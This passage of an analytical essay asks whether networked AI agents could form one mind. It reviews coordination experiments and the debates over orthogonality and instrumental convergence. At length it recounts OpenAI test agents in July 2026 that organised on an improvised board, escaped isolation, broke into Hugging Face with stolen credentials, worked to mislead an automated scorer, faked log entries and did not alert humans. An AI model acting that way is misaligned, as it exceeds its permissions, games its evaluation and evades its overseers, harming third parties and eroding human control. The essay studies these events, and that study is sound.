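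In their *Reply* (2025), the experimenters point out that every model they questioned assumed it was playing against one opponent. An agent that stuck rigidly to its first successful letter, as the models recommended, would have prevented general agreement, because different pairs start with different letters. Their most persuasive point is that a group that was only reproducing a known outcome would not change its letter when a few stubborn agents appeared. The dispute matters less for claim 4 than it seems to, because a network that had learned from textbooks how groups reach agreement would still have agreed on something that no person chose.

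In a follow-up, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) used pairs of words that are more meaningful than letters. They recorded how four models respond to every possible memory in a two-word game, then used those records to simulate groups too large to run directly. Single copies of all four models had almost the same preference between "her" and "his", yet groups running Qwen or Phi settled on "her", and groups running GPT-4o or Llama settled on "his". A single copy of Llama preferred "straight" to "gay", while groups of six or more leaned towards "gay".

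Bigger groups were also more predictable. In small groups, early chance results could decide which word won. Above a certain size, the same word won every time, if the group agreed at all. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words, so a trial with 20 agents can be a poor guide to a network of 20,000. All the agents in each simulated group ran the same model, which is unlikely on the open internet.

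A convention, such as preferring the letter M or driving on the left, is a shared way of doing something rather than a goal. It could still be dangerous if it determined what counts as finishing a job. Suppose warehouse agents work in pairs, and a pair finishes sooner when both agents skip a safety check. Skipping the check could spread through the warehouse much as the preference for M spread through the groups. No experiment has shown this, and choosing letters is fairly different from choosing aims.

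### Hostility, indifference and plain bad incentives

A hostile network would have harming people as a goal in itself, most plausibly because a person gave it that goal. An indifferent network would pursue something else, such as cheaper electricity, and harm people because its goal gave it no reason not to. A network can also harm people without any shared goal, even if every agent in it serves its own user faithfully.

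Suppose ten people each have an agent that buys concert tickets. An agent can flood the booking site with requests, which gets its user a better seat, worth 2. But the flood slows the site, which takes 0.5 from each of the ten users, including the agent's own.

| Agents flooding the site | Result for a user whose agent floods | Result for a user whose agent doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +1.5 | −0.5 |
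| 4 | 0 | −2 |
| 5 | −0.5 | −2.5 |
| 9 | −2.5 | −4.5 |
| 10 | −3 | – |

Whatever the other agents do, an agent improves its own user's result by 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 if it floods the site. So all ten do it, and every user ends up at 2 − (10 × 0.5) = −3, which is worse than if no agent had flooded it. If one agent stopped while the others continued, its user's result would fall from −3 to −4.5.

The users suffer this harm because their agents act separately. Each flood gives one user a benefit of 2 but causes losses totaling 5 across the ten users, so a network mind that aimed at their total benefit would never send one.

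A fee of more than 1.5 for each flood would solve the problem, if somebody could impose it. Reid and colleagues sort groups of agents by who governs them. If one organization runs all ten agents, it can order them to stop. If several organizations share a platform, they can agree on a rule, but none of them can enforce it alone. On the open internet, there is no central authority to set the fee.

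### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. If he is right, great intelligence would not guarantee good aims, and a highly intelligent collective could still be indifferent to people.

The argument for the orthogonality thesis treats intelligence as skill at finding means to an end, and the search for means works the same way whatever the end is. A chess program looks for moves that lead to high-scoring positions. If a programmer reverses the sign of the scores, the program will look for ways to lose, and do it just as skillfully. Better search is therefore no reason to expect better goals. In the usual example, a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips turns everything within reach into them, including people. The thesis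 allows for odd exceptions, such as the goal of becoming stupid.

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that people who rely on the orthogonality thesis use "intelligence" in two senses. When they predict that a superintelligence will escape human control, they mean general intelligence that exceeds human ability at nearly everything. When they say that intelligence can go with any goal, they mean only skill at reaching a given goal. But general intelligence would include the ability to reason about ethics. People sometimes reflect on their goals and change them, so a machine that thinks better than people should be able to recognize that making paperclips does not justify mass killing.

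Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, agrees that such a machine could reflect on its goal but expects the machine to keep it. The machine's only standard for deciding whether protecting ecosystems would be a better goal than making paperclips is the number of paperclips. By that standard, switching nearly always looks like a mistake. Häggström allows an exception in which the machine switches because doing so would lead to more paperclips. A more powerful AI threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds, but promises a mountain of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the machine adopts the new goal.

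Häggström suggests that people change their goals more easily than machines would because people are confused about what they want. This explanation works well for a machine built around one fixed goal. Language models have no such goal in their code, so they may change their goals as easily as the people whose writing they were trained on. Häggström also leaves open whether objective moral truths could change the goals of a machine that understood them.

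A machine might understand an instruction perfectly and still have a different goal, just as a tax lawyer may know exactly what the legislature intended and still advise a client to use the loophole. Pinker objects that a machine clever enough to outwit humanity would hardly misread a simple instruction, but that does not rule out a different goal. He also expects engineers to test a system before they give it power. That is reasonable for a single product, but no one engineer can test every combination of agents from different companies.

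A more damaging criticism is that the thesis concerns only what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that writers defend this modest claim and then rely on a much stronger one, that harmful goals are likely. This criticism is fair, because developers don't choose goals blindly, and a system trained for a task seems more likely to pursue that task than a random alternative. That leaves the thesis as a warning that intelligence alone does not guarantee good aims.

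### Instrumental convergence

A second argument is that danger is likely whatever the final goal is. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro listed "basic AI drives", tendencies he said would be present unless somebody specifically counteracted them. Bostrom developed the idea into the instrumental convergence thesis, the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means.

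An agent cannot make paperclips, prove theorems or fetch coffee while it is switched off, so almost any goal gives it a reason to stay on. It also has a reason to resist changes to its goal, because it would then stop working towards the old one. More intelligence, better technology and more resources would help with most goals. Even an agent whose only goal was to calculate the digits of π could always use more computers. Such an agent might harm people because they could get in its way, or because their bodies contain material it could use.

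Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds a gap in this argument. Resources may be useful to an agent that has them, but it doesn't follow that the agent will try to get them. Being a billionaire would help most people with their plans, yet few try to become one, because the attempt takes years and usually fails. An agent that only wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to build an empire first. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, makes the same distinction.

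Some defenders reply that these costs would be tiny for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says the costs are low is guessing at the agent's desires. According to the orthogonality thesis, nobody can infer those desires from the agent's intelligence.

Gallow then takes the thesis literally. He imagines a superintelligence called Sia, picks her desires at random from all possible desires, and works out what she would probably choose. In a single choice between two options, she is equally likely to prefer either. With *n* options, each has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being her choice, which is 25 percent for three options. So someone who knows nothing about her desires should not be very confident that she would avoid any particular option.

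He does find three biases. Sia somewhat favors acts that leave less to chance, tends to keep the desires she has, and favors acts that give her more choices later. To illustrate the third bias, suppose she can take today's prize or wait for one of nine others later. If her desires are random, today's prize is her favorite only one time in ten, so she will wait nine times out of ten.

A preference for having more choices later can lead an agent to risk its own survival. Gallow describes a game in which Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which has a one-in-six chance of killing her but offers the same choice again if she lives. Because roulette leads to more choices, a randomly motivated Sia is more likely to play it than someone who values safety would expect. Gallow concludes that the biases give some reason for worry but do not make catastrophe the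 default.

Defenders of convergence can fairly object that nobody would build Sia. Companies build agents for long, profitable tasks, and on such tasks computing power, access to accounts and freedom from interruption nearly always help. If so, real agents would seek these things more often than agents with random desires would. But this defense depends on how companies train and use agents, which Gallow says people should study instead of relying on abstract reasoning. The conduct of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is more relevant here than any theorem about random desires.

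Even the claim that agents will protect their goals has critics. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that an agent is irrational only if it fails to take the means to a goal it has at the time, so it isn't irrational for failing to pursue a goal it has dropped. A student who stops wanting to be a doctor, for example, isn't irrational for skipping anatomy lectures. One reply, in a LessWrong post about the paper, is that AI systems may still judge the future by their present values, because people do and developers are likely to build systems that resemble people in this respect. AI systems may therefore protect their goals even if rationality doesn't require them to.

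### What the arguments must assume about a group

Both theses were about single machines. They apply to a group only if it meets further conditions, starting with a steady goal. The simulated countries that chose a dictator by lot had clever enough citizens, but each country's goals changed with every draw.

A group's skill, unlike a chess program's, also depends on its goal. If half the agents in a hospital refuse to cut the power to a ward, the group will be worse at cutting power than at finding beds. The orthogonality thesis holds for a group only if its members don't object to its goal or can't see what their combined work will do. The second condition is easy to meet. The agent that switched off the vaccine refrigerator, for example, might have refused if it had known what was inside.

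Müller and Cannon's hope that a single superintelligence would reconsider and abandon a terrible goal is harder to extend to groups. A company can reconsider its aims at a board meeting, but agents that have drifted into a convention may have no procedure for examining it, even if each of them could reason well about ethics.

Instrumental convergence has a different problem, because what helps a group may not help its members. Suppose ten agents with ten different goals all want more computing power. For each agent, the nearest supply may be the chips that the others are using, so the argument implies that the agents would compete with each other before they united against people. For the group to protect itself as one machine would, some members must be willing to give up their chips, or be switched off, for the benefit of the rest. Agents trained to care whether the job gets done might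 do this, but agents that care only about their own results would need something to stop them from free riding. Even those agents could cooperate on a single issue, such as resisting a general shutdown, just as rival companies lobby together against a tax.

A group's goal may also be harder to preserve than a single machine's. A machine can keep its goal in one place, but a convention exists only in the habits of a group's members. In one experiment, a single agent that never changed its own behavior changed the habits of 48 agents. That would make it easier for an engineer to correct a group, but also for an intruder to corrupt it.

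## The OpenAI agents that organized themselves in July 2026

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, found one another without help, and nobody had asked them to cooperate. This case is therefore a better test of claim 2, that connected computers can form one mind, than experiments in which researchers put agents together.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the most detailed account of what the agents did. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies AI safety. They found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

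The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each had to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and bring back some data, called a flag, as proof. The test's developers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the tasks are unintentionally impossible, because the weakness doesn't let anyone in. The agents that went looking for help were mostly stuck. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another were among the 198, out of 898, that none of the company's models had ever solved.

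### From one request to 1,200 agents

The agents discovered that they could leave notes for one another in a service that OpenAI ran for another purpose. On the evening of July 8, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a short request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. "We've found other agents!" one wrote in its chain of thought, the text a model writes to itself while it works. The agent that had started the message board didn't realize it had done so, and reasoned that many agents had discovered messaging at the same moment and were already a collective. A chain of thought is useful evidence, but the reasons a model writes down are not always what caused its behavior.

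Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They held off submitting the flags because they had read the research paper about ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained them. Most of their later work was an attempt to mislead that scorer. OpenAI had never included the check, so an agent that submitted its flag on the first night would have received full marks.

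This complicates claim 3, that a network mind would be more capable than its parts. Wijk and colleagues believe that the group reached some milestones that no single agent of similar ability would have reached. Some experiments needed a group because an agent whose run had ended could not see the result, but other agents could. However, the group applied all its ingenuity to a problem that did not exist, and it never found a general way to fool the scorer.

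The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to find clues there about the scorer. They escaped their isolation, found other people's login details on the public internet, and entered the company's systems on July 11. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers and took full control of at least one machine, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Hugging Face shut them out on July 13. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own agents until July 20.

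### Owners, holds and vetoes

About ten hours after the first message, a second agent arrived with the same task as the founder, but it could use much more computing before its run ended. The founder handed over its notes. Its successor reasoned that it should find a way to delegate, "not own everything", and sent hundreds of assignments. The recipients often passed on parts of the work. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had at some point received work traceable to this coordinator.

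The agents also developed rules for sharing things. An agent could declare itself the "owner" of a file, ask everyone to HOLD while it worked, or VETO another agent's plan. In one team, only the owner was supposed to put a particular file into shared storage. The file vanished and the owner didn't answer. A second agent had a copy but hesitated to break the rule. It looked up how long a teammate had waited in an earlier case, announced a countdown, and uploaded its copy when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked it.

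Another agent had found a way to send email from an account belonging to a computer that the agents had hacked. It considered writing to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and asked the group to approve or veto the plan. A second agent vetoed it as social engineering, which means manipulating a person to get into a system, and the first agent dropped the plan.

The rules often failed. One agent announced a risky plan, allowed about 40 seconds for vetoes, and went ahead when none came. Another found that somebody had overwritten its work despite its HOLD. OpenAI quotes one agent complaining that another had ignored requests to pause and was blocking everyone else's queue.

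Some conventions spread much as the letters did in the naming game. On July 9 an agent set up a personal mailbox on the board, but nobody wrote to it. About five hours later a different agent, apparently unaware of the first, set up its own mailbox, and others copied the idea. On July 13, after one agent accidentally posted under another's name, several agents began to sign their messages cryptographically, which lets a reader check that a message comes from the holder of a particular key. Nineteen agents published keys and signed 429 messages that day. At least one agent seems to have obeyed a signed message without checking the signature.

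Most of the time, most agents used the board simply to ask questions and post tips. By the investigators' rough count, more than 37,000 messages shared information or ideas, and about 19,000 asked for something. Only about 3,800 were for coordination, such as holds, vetoes and claims of ownership.

### Agents that gave up their own runs

Some of the group's experiments could crash the agent running them, making it fail its own task. The main coordinator appointed recruiters to find volunteers, usually agents with little budget left. One early volunteer agreed to try something that might shut it down for good and promised to report back, but never did. Over the next ten minutes the others grew worried, and then warned everybody not to repeat the test.

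An agent called KAM1196A also promised to take part in such an experiment, reasoning, "We should obey collective." It then tried to put the experiment off for two hours, and another agent pressed it to keep its word, arguing that the results would "save hundreds". KAM1196A noted that its instinct was not to throw away its remaining budget, but that going ahead was fair. It apparently went ahead, although the investigators could not confirm this.

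The agents' sacrifice resembles that of soldiers dying for their country, except that the agents believed they had little to lose. KAM1196A had already seen the correct flag, and the agents believed the scorer would disqualify any agent that had seen it too early. They called such agents "poisoned". Another poisoned agent, which still had a very large budget, reasoned that its prospects were perhaps already near zero, so sacrifice was rational. They were wrong, because the check did not exist and they could still have passed.

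By contrast, an agent that expected to pass withdrew from one of the riskier experiments, which it had proposed itself and others had tried. It withdrew minutes before submitting its answer because it estimated that the risk to its task was too high for what the group would learn.

### Agents that refused

At least one agent refused to join the attack after seeing what another agent had done to Hugging Face, which it described as malicious. A second agent found that it could reboot or delete Hugging Face's machines and chose not to because of "huge ethical risks", but it kept using stolen login details.

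Many agents acknowledged that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but these doubts rarely changed what they did. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 percent took part. A search of all the transcripts, the records of what each agent did and wrote, found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did. Some thought it wasn't their job, others saw no easy way to do it, and a few raised their concerns on the board instead.

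### Whether this was one mind

One reason to call the group one mind is that dozens or hundreds of agents with different tasks worked together on methods that would help all of them. Wijk and colleagues noticed no free riders, although an agent could easily have taken the others' discoveries and worked only on its own task. Explicit trades of help between agents were rare.

News also changed what the whole group did, which could not have happened among copies that never communicate. About 20 percent of the agents on the board were working on Hugging Face when one of them confirmed a way in, and within hours the share rose to more than 90 percent.

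Some of the rules lasted longer than the agents that made them. The founder's research continued under its successor. After July 13, a later set of agents found the board and adopted the signatures that earlier agents had introduced. Agents also treated orders from the group as reasons to act even when they were reluctant, as KAM1196A was.

The small number of agents that joined is only limited evidence against a single mind. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and even if the total was only 20,000, just 6 percent used the board. However, most of the others probably never found it, and nearly all the agents already using it when the attack began took part. The low percentage suggests that the group had not absorbed the network it was running on, but it is little evidence of how united its members were.

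The lack of a single leader is an even weaker objection. The agent that sent so many assignments was not a main coordinator of the attack, which was largely the work of other agents. But a brain is not thought to need a ruling neuron, and a group that merely obeyed one agent would resemble a botnet more than a mind.

Dissent is more of a problem, because these agents could carry out two conflicting plans at once and wreck each other's work, whereas a person torn between two plans has only one body to act with. The agents had vetoes and holds but no agreed way to decide which ones counted. Companies usually have such a procedure, which is one reason they meet List and Pettit's conditions for agency better than this group did.

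The most serious objection is that the group may not have had a goal of its own. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could have several motives. Ninety-seven wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts. Only 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labor, and 21 mentioned helping their peers. If nearly every agent wanted the same information for its own test, these individual motives can explain much of the attack without a group goal.

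The comparison to students doesn't explain everything, because a student who expects to fail has no reason to help the others pass. OpenAI also reports that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began collecting whatever might help the collective. One of them wrote that it had "diverged" from the original challenge into work for the swarm. But nobody found the group pursuing a final goal unrelated to the test.

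Early on July 12 a large fraction of the agents stopped at the same moment, probably because an outside process ended their runs. None of the eleven agents that the investigators' analysis ranked as the attack's most important coordinators was left. The attack dwindled, and on July 13 many of the remaining agents turned to OpenAI's own systems under a new coordinator. This was a rough, unplanned test of how unified the agents were, since a tightly unified group might have replaced its lost coordinators and continued the attack. The result is hard to interpret, though, because there were far fewer agents by then and the attack had produced little of use about the scorer.

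David Krueger told CBS News that a beehive may be better seen as "one single mind", and offered bees as an analogy for AI swarms. He pointed out that everything bees do, from collecting food to fighting off predators, serves the hive's survival and reproduction. The agents resembled bees in dividing work without a ruler and in risking themselves for the others. But as far as anyone has found, they did not treat the group's survival as their purpose. They kept backups and passed on notes because these helped with the test. Bees also differ from the agents in that their hive lasts for years and they cannot leave it to pursue goals of their own.

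Alexei Grinbaum, of the French research center CEA-Saclay, takes a position between the two in *The Hermon Moment* (2026). He distinguishes the message board, which only stored text, from what he calls "the Board", the social order that developed among the agents using it. Nobody created the Board deliberately. It continued after particular agents left, contained different roles, and gave agents reasons to act. He describes it as "less than corporate agency and more than statistical aggregation".

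Grinbaum calls the process self-transcendence, meaning that a group produces an order through its own interactions and then experiences that order as imposed from outside. A queue, for example, consists only of people standing in line, yet each feels bound to wait. On this view, the Board had real effects on its members without being conscious or a person. It had no fixed membership, no single decision procedure, and no way for anyone to hold it responsible.

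The title refers to an ancient Jewish story in which two hundred angels swear an oath on Mount Hermon and become conspirators. Grinbaum found no such oath in the published record of the agents, only many small acts such as answering a request or respecting a HOLD. Within days, journalists were describing a "swarm" and a "hive mind", which gave the story a main character. He thinks people may need stories like this to understand 70,000 messages, but he warns that blaming a rogue collective can draw attention away from the people who built and supervised the agents.

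Grinbaum's middle position fits the evidence better than either extreme. Someone who treated the group as one agent trying to learn about the scorer could have predicted the rush towards Hugging Face, but not whether the next HOLD would work. But his account relies heavily on a few vivid lines of reasoning, and he concedes that nobody knows how typical they are.

### Training to cooperate and persist

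The agents may have organized themselves because OpenAI had trained them to work together. About 95 percent of those in the attack ran one unreleased research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI said it had trained the research model to advance "persistence and multiagent collaboration", according to CyberScoop. OpenAI often trains agents to share a task using tools made for the purpose, and it believes the models carried this habit over to situations where they were supposed to work alone.

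The model had also had practice. On May 12, during training, an agent that needed a missing file left a note asking whether another agent had it. The next day, other agents found such notes and began to add their own. OpenAI's technical report states that the research model was in training while this earlier board existed. Unauthorized messages became more common over one training run that contributed to the model. Snooping for hidden files and test code also became more common, and the training rewarded it.

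OpenAI's staff saw some of this at the time. In late June they linked odd activity on the network to an ExploitGym run that was using an improvised message board, and decided they did not need to stop the run. In early July they rebuilt the affected service after it crashed, which happened to erase the board. They resumed testing on July 7, and the agents had a new board the next day.

The agents made matters worse by rarely giving up, even on tasks they had judged impossible. The ones that drove the attack also used enormous amounts of computing power to think. To measure what the models could do, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. Krueger compares this to taking the handcuffs off a group of prisoners to see how they behave.

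If this explanation is right, connection alone did not produce the behavior. Moltbook nominally connected far more agents, but nearly all of the test questions that researchers posted there went unanswered. The agents at OpenAI had similar tasks, mostly ran on the same model, and had a strong incentive to find help and a history of cooperating. The two cases differ in too many ways to show which of these factors mattered most.

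The explanation comes from OpenAI, which trained the agents and might rather find a fault it can fix than a general danger, but it hardly flatters the company. An OpenAI researcher whom Wijk and colleagues interviewed also noted that the agents had learned to collaborate in certain cases. That might be why they acted on requests from the board, but the investigators did not look into this. Agents from other companies have improvised message boards too, so the tendency is probably not limited to one OpenAI model, although those agents may have had similar training.

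Nobody has published the obvious experiment, which would give the same tasks, and the same chance to communicate, to a model that had never learned to work in a team. If that model ignored the other agents completely, the result would count against the idea that a network becomes a mind once it has enough connections. It would still be of limited comfort, because developers deliberately train agents to cooperate and customers want them to. The fear that companies will build agents that cooperate on the wrong things would remain.

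### What the investigators could not check

OpenAI limited the outside investigators to the period from June 26 to July 13, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. The questions did not cover how the behavior arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The agreement also did not cover the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, between July 13 and July 19.

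Wijk and colleagues spent six days at the company. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word-pieces long, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. The model made mistakes that the investigators missed for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent's conduct was plainly malicious and deceptive. Wijk and colleagues warn that it may have made the agents look better coordinated than they were, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them. Much of the evidence for a single mind consists of striking examples that this model selected, so the case for a single mind may look stronger than it is.

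The transcripts also have gaps, and about 7 percent contain entries that agents faked while practicing ways to mislead the scorer. All the fakes the investigators found were small and obvious. The investigators could not question the main model or repeat the test with it because OpenAI had locked it away after the attack.

The investigators took no payment, but they accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. They admit they knew they risked discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in again, but they stand by their conclusions. OpenAI could remove any information that was not already public, and it limited them to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. They say they note every removal that was important to their conclusions. One removed passage describes how the company trained and used the main model.

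## How dependence on networked computers enters the argument

Claim 5 concerns a network that society depends on too heavily to switch off. Hugging Face was in the opposite situation when it shut OpenAI's agents out of its systems two days after they got in. The decision was easy because the agents were only taking a test and nobody relied on them.

People use this dependence to support two claims. The first is that dependence helps to create a network mind, because each decision that people hand over to computers connects more machines and removes a person from between them. The second is that dependence prevents people from shutting the network down, because stopping it would do more harm than tolerating it. Either claim could be true without the other. A country might be helpless without its telephone exchanges even if they never formed a mind, and a mind might form among networked machines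 that only played chess, which anyone could unplug because nobody would depend on them.

### Forster, Kaczynski and Joy

The second claim is older than the electronic computer. In *The Machine Stops*, Forster (1909) imagined people living alone in small, six-sided underground rooms, where a vast Machine supplies their light, air, food and conversation. Interesting Literature's *A Summary and Analysis of E. M. Forster's 'The Machine Stops'* (2021) recounts how people come to worship the Machine as a god. A lecturer named Vashti laughs when her son warns her that it is stopping, but later she complains to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus about faults in the music it plays her. The Mending Apparatus also needs repair, and when the Machine finally stops, the people who depend on it die.

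In Forster's story, nobody wants to switch the Machine off, and it has no intentions toward anyone. People die because it breaks down. The story shows how completely people can come to depend on a machine, but it doesn't support the idea that dependence creates a mind.

The computer scientist Bill Joy, a cofounder of Sun Microsystems, gave the best-known modern version of this worry in the essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (Joy, 2000). The essay quotes a passage about how people could drift into dependence on machines without ever deciding to give up power. In this passage, society becomes more complex and machines become more intelligent, so people let the machines make more decisions because the results are better. Eventually the decisions that keep the system running are too complex for people to make, and people depend on the machines so much that "turning them off would amount to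 suicide".

The passage came from Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose mail bombs killed three people and badly injured a friend of Joy's. Joy read the passage in a book by Kurzweil before he learned who wrote it. He considered Kaczynski criminally insane but thought his argument deserved an answer.

One answer to Kaczynski is that people who cannot make a decision themselves may still be able to choose who makes it. Airline passengers cannot fly the plane, but the airline can replace the pilot. Kaczynski's conclusion follows only if people have no other system to switch to, or cannot tell which system is performing badly. He also considered a future in which people keep control of the machines, but he expected a tiny elite to hold most of that control.

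### The 2006 survey

In 2006, Pew Research Center's *The Future of the Internet II* asked internet experts whether they agreed with a similar prediction. In this scenario, by 2020 software agents and distributed control would remove people almost completely from some key activities, such as surveillance and security, and as a result "technology beyond our control will generate dangers and dependencies" that nobody would recognize until they were impossible to reverse. Of the 742 participants, 42 percent agreed and 54 percent disagreed.

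The result is hard to interpret because the question combined several predictions. Many of the engineers who disagreed objected to the words "impossible to reverse", so they may still have expected a lot of dependence. The prediction is also nearly impossible to check, because if nobody had noticed any such danger by 2020, that would be what it predicted. Pew wrote it to provoke discussion, and the respondents were not a random sample of experts.

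Their comments are more useful than the totals. Fred Baker, who chaired the board of the Internet Society, wrote that no computer would be completely out of control until it could stop people from unplugging it. Pekka Nikander of Ericsson Research thought any technical change was reversible as long as people controlled the police and other armed forces, but that the reversal might be a socioeconomic collapse, which is close to Kaczynski's point. The programmer Seth Finkelstein, writing 20 years ago, dismissed the whole idea as "the AI bogeyman", which he said was always about 20 years away.

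Others were more worried about ordinary failures. Robert Shaw of the International Telecommunication Union said that people understood little about how failures multiply across a network. Gwynne Kostin, who worked for the US Department of Homeland Security, recalled that during Hurricane Katrina somebody had suggested a data standard for emergencies while the power was out and the equipment was under water.

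*The Future of Human Agency* (Anderson and Rainie, 2023), a later survey, found experts split again. Fifty-six percent expected that by 2035 designers would not make it easy for people to control most decisions that involve technology, and 44 percent expected that they would.

### Whether dependence creates a mind

The first claim has three premises:

1. When people hand decisions to computers, they connect machines to one another and remove people from between them.
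2. With enough connections and few enough people in between, the machines will act as one agent.
3. People will continue to hand over decisions.

The first premise is only partly true. A patient can depend completely on a pacemaker that has no network connection. Connected machines are often cheaper to run, so dependence and connection tend to grow together, but the removal of people probably matters more. A clerk who copies figures from one computer to another may notice that an order for 40,000 wheelchairs must be a mistake. If a direct link replaces the clerk, the second computer places the order without anyone checking it.

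Keeping a person in the middle does not help if that person has no authority. Leigh Estabrook, another respondent to the 2006 survey, gave the example of an airline agent who tells a passenger that "the computer won't allow it".

The second premise is much weaker. Connections alone didn't give the telephone system aims or make Moltbook's members work together. The July 2026 agents came closer to acting as one, but OpenAI was trying to keep them apart, and no essential service depended on them. Their shared training and similar tasks explain this better than dependence does. Dependence could still make such a group more dangerous, because agents that already run warehouses and hospital admissions can affect more.

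The third premise is the most plausible of the three, because a company that refuses to automate may lose business to one that does. But people who depend on a system have a reason to keep it predictable. Many power companies, for example, separate their control systems from the public internet.

### Fast failures without a goal

Programs in the American stock market have already reacted to one another faster than people could follow. On May 6, 2010, according to a joint report by the two federal market regulators, a mutual fund company used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program set its pace at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume and ignored the price. High-speed trading programs bought some of the contracts and began passing them back and forth. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more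 than they started with. Their trading raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster.

The Dow Jones index fell by almost 1,000 points, about 9 percent, and some shares in large companies briefly sold for a cent. Then an automatic safeguard stopped trading in the futures contracts for five seconds. Buyers returned, and most prices recovered within about 15 minutes. Prosecutors later blamed part of this "flash crash" on Navinder Sarao, a trader in London who had placed large orders that he intended to cancel.

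If the programs had together formed an agent whose goal was lower prices, they would be expected to resume selling after the pause or find another way to push prices down, but prices rose instead. Each program had followed its own simple rule, and the crash was an unintended result of how those rules interacted.

The Amazon cloud outage of October 20, 2025, also began with programs interfering with each other. According to Amazon, two copies of a program were updating the address list for one of its databases. One copy ran slowly and replaced a new list with an old one. The other then deleted the old list because it was out of date. This left the database with no address, so other programs couldn't find it. Engineers had to fix the problem by hand. They restored the database in less than three hours, but services that relied on it kept failing, and the outage lasted about 15 hours in all.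 Downdetector, a site where people report outages, received more than 17 million reports.

A month later, a database change caused an outage at Cloudflare, whose systems handle traffic for about a fifth of all websites. The change made a file too big for the software that read it. The system produced a new copy of the file every five minutes, and initially only some copies were faulty. The service therefore failed and recovered every few minutes, and the company's engineers at first suspected an attack.

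### Whether dependence removes the off switch

The second claim needs four premises:

1. Essential services run on the network.
2. Nobody can stop the dangerous part of the network without stopping those services.
3. Stopping them would cost more than leaving the network on.
4. People will therefore leave it on.

An accident on July 19, 2024, tested the first of these. The security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that made Windows computers crash. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million machines, fewer than 1 percent of those running Windows, had already failed. Technicians had to repair many of them one at a time. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights, and hospitals postponed operations. Parametrix, which insures companies against such failures, estimated that the largest American companies lost $5.4 billion.

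The outage confirms that essential services depend on networked computers, but it was far from suicide. Hospitals used paper, and most airlines were flying normally again within days. But stopping every computer would do far more than 100 times the damage, because no working computers would be left to help with the recovery.

The second premise is doubtful today. The network consists of many systems that can be switched off separately, so a hospital could turn off its AI agents while keeping its patient records and telephones. In 2010 the exchange stopped trading in one kind of contract for a few seconds, which was enough to stop the fall in prices. The premise could become true if the hospital dismissed its admissions staff and nobody else knew how to do their work. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that institutions lose some of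 their capacity for judgment each time they bypass people. Keeping trained staff in reserve prevents this, but it costs money every year and looks wasteful until something goes wrong.

The third premise depends on how dangerous the network is. Suppose a shutdown would cost C, leaving a hostile network on would cost H, and the probability that the network is hostile is p. A shutdown is worth it if

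p × H > C, or p > C/H

If the harm from a hostile network (H) is $10 trillion and the cost of switching it off (C) is $100 billion, people should switch it off once they think there is more than a 1 percent chance that it is hostile. If they become so dependent on the network that C rises to $2 trillion, the threshold rises to 20 percent. They can still switch it off, but they need stronger evidence before doing so. Kaczynski's "suicide" is the extreme case, where C is as large as H and even certainty that the network is hostile would hardly justify a shutdown.

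This calculation also assumes that whoever controls the switch cares about everybody's losses. A cloud company that shut down its servers would lose customers immediately, and it would face lawsuits if the threat wasn't real. Even if the threat was real, the company might never be able to prove it. So the fourth premise could be true even when a shutdown would be best for society. Baker was right about the power plug, but he left out the losses to whoever pulls it.

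People can also leave a system running because they don't see the danger. In late June 2026, OpenAI's staff noticed an improvised message board and decided not to stop the test, although stopping it would not have disrupted essential services such as hospitals.

### Losing influence without a takeover

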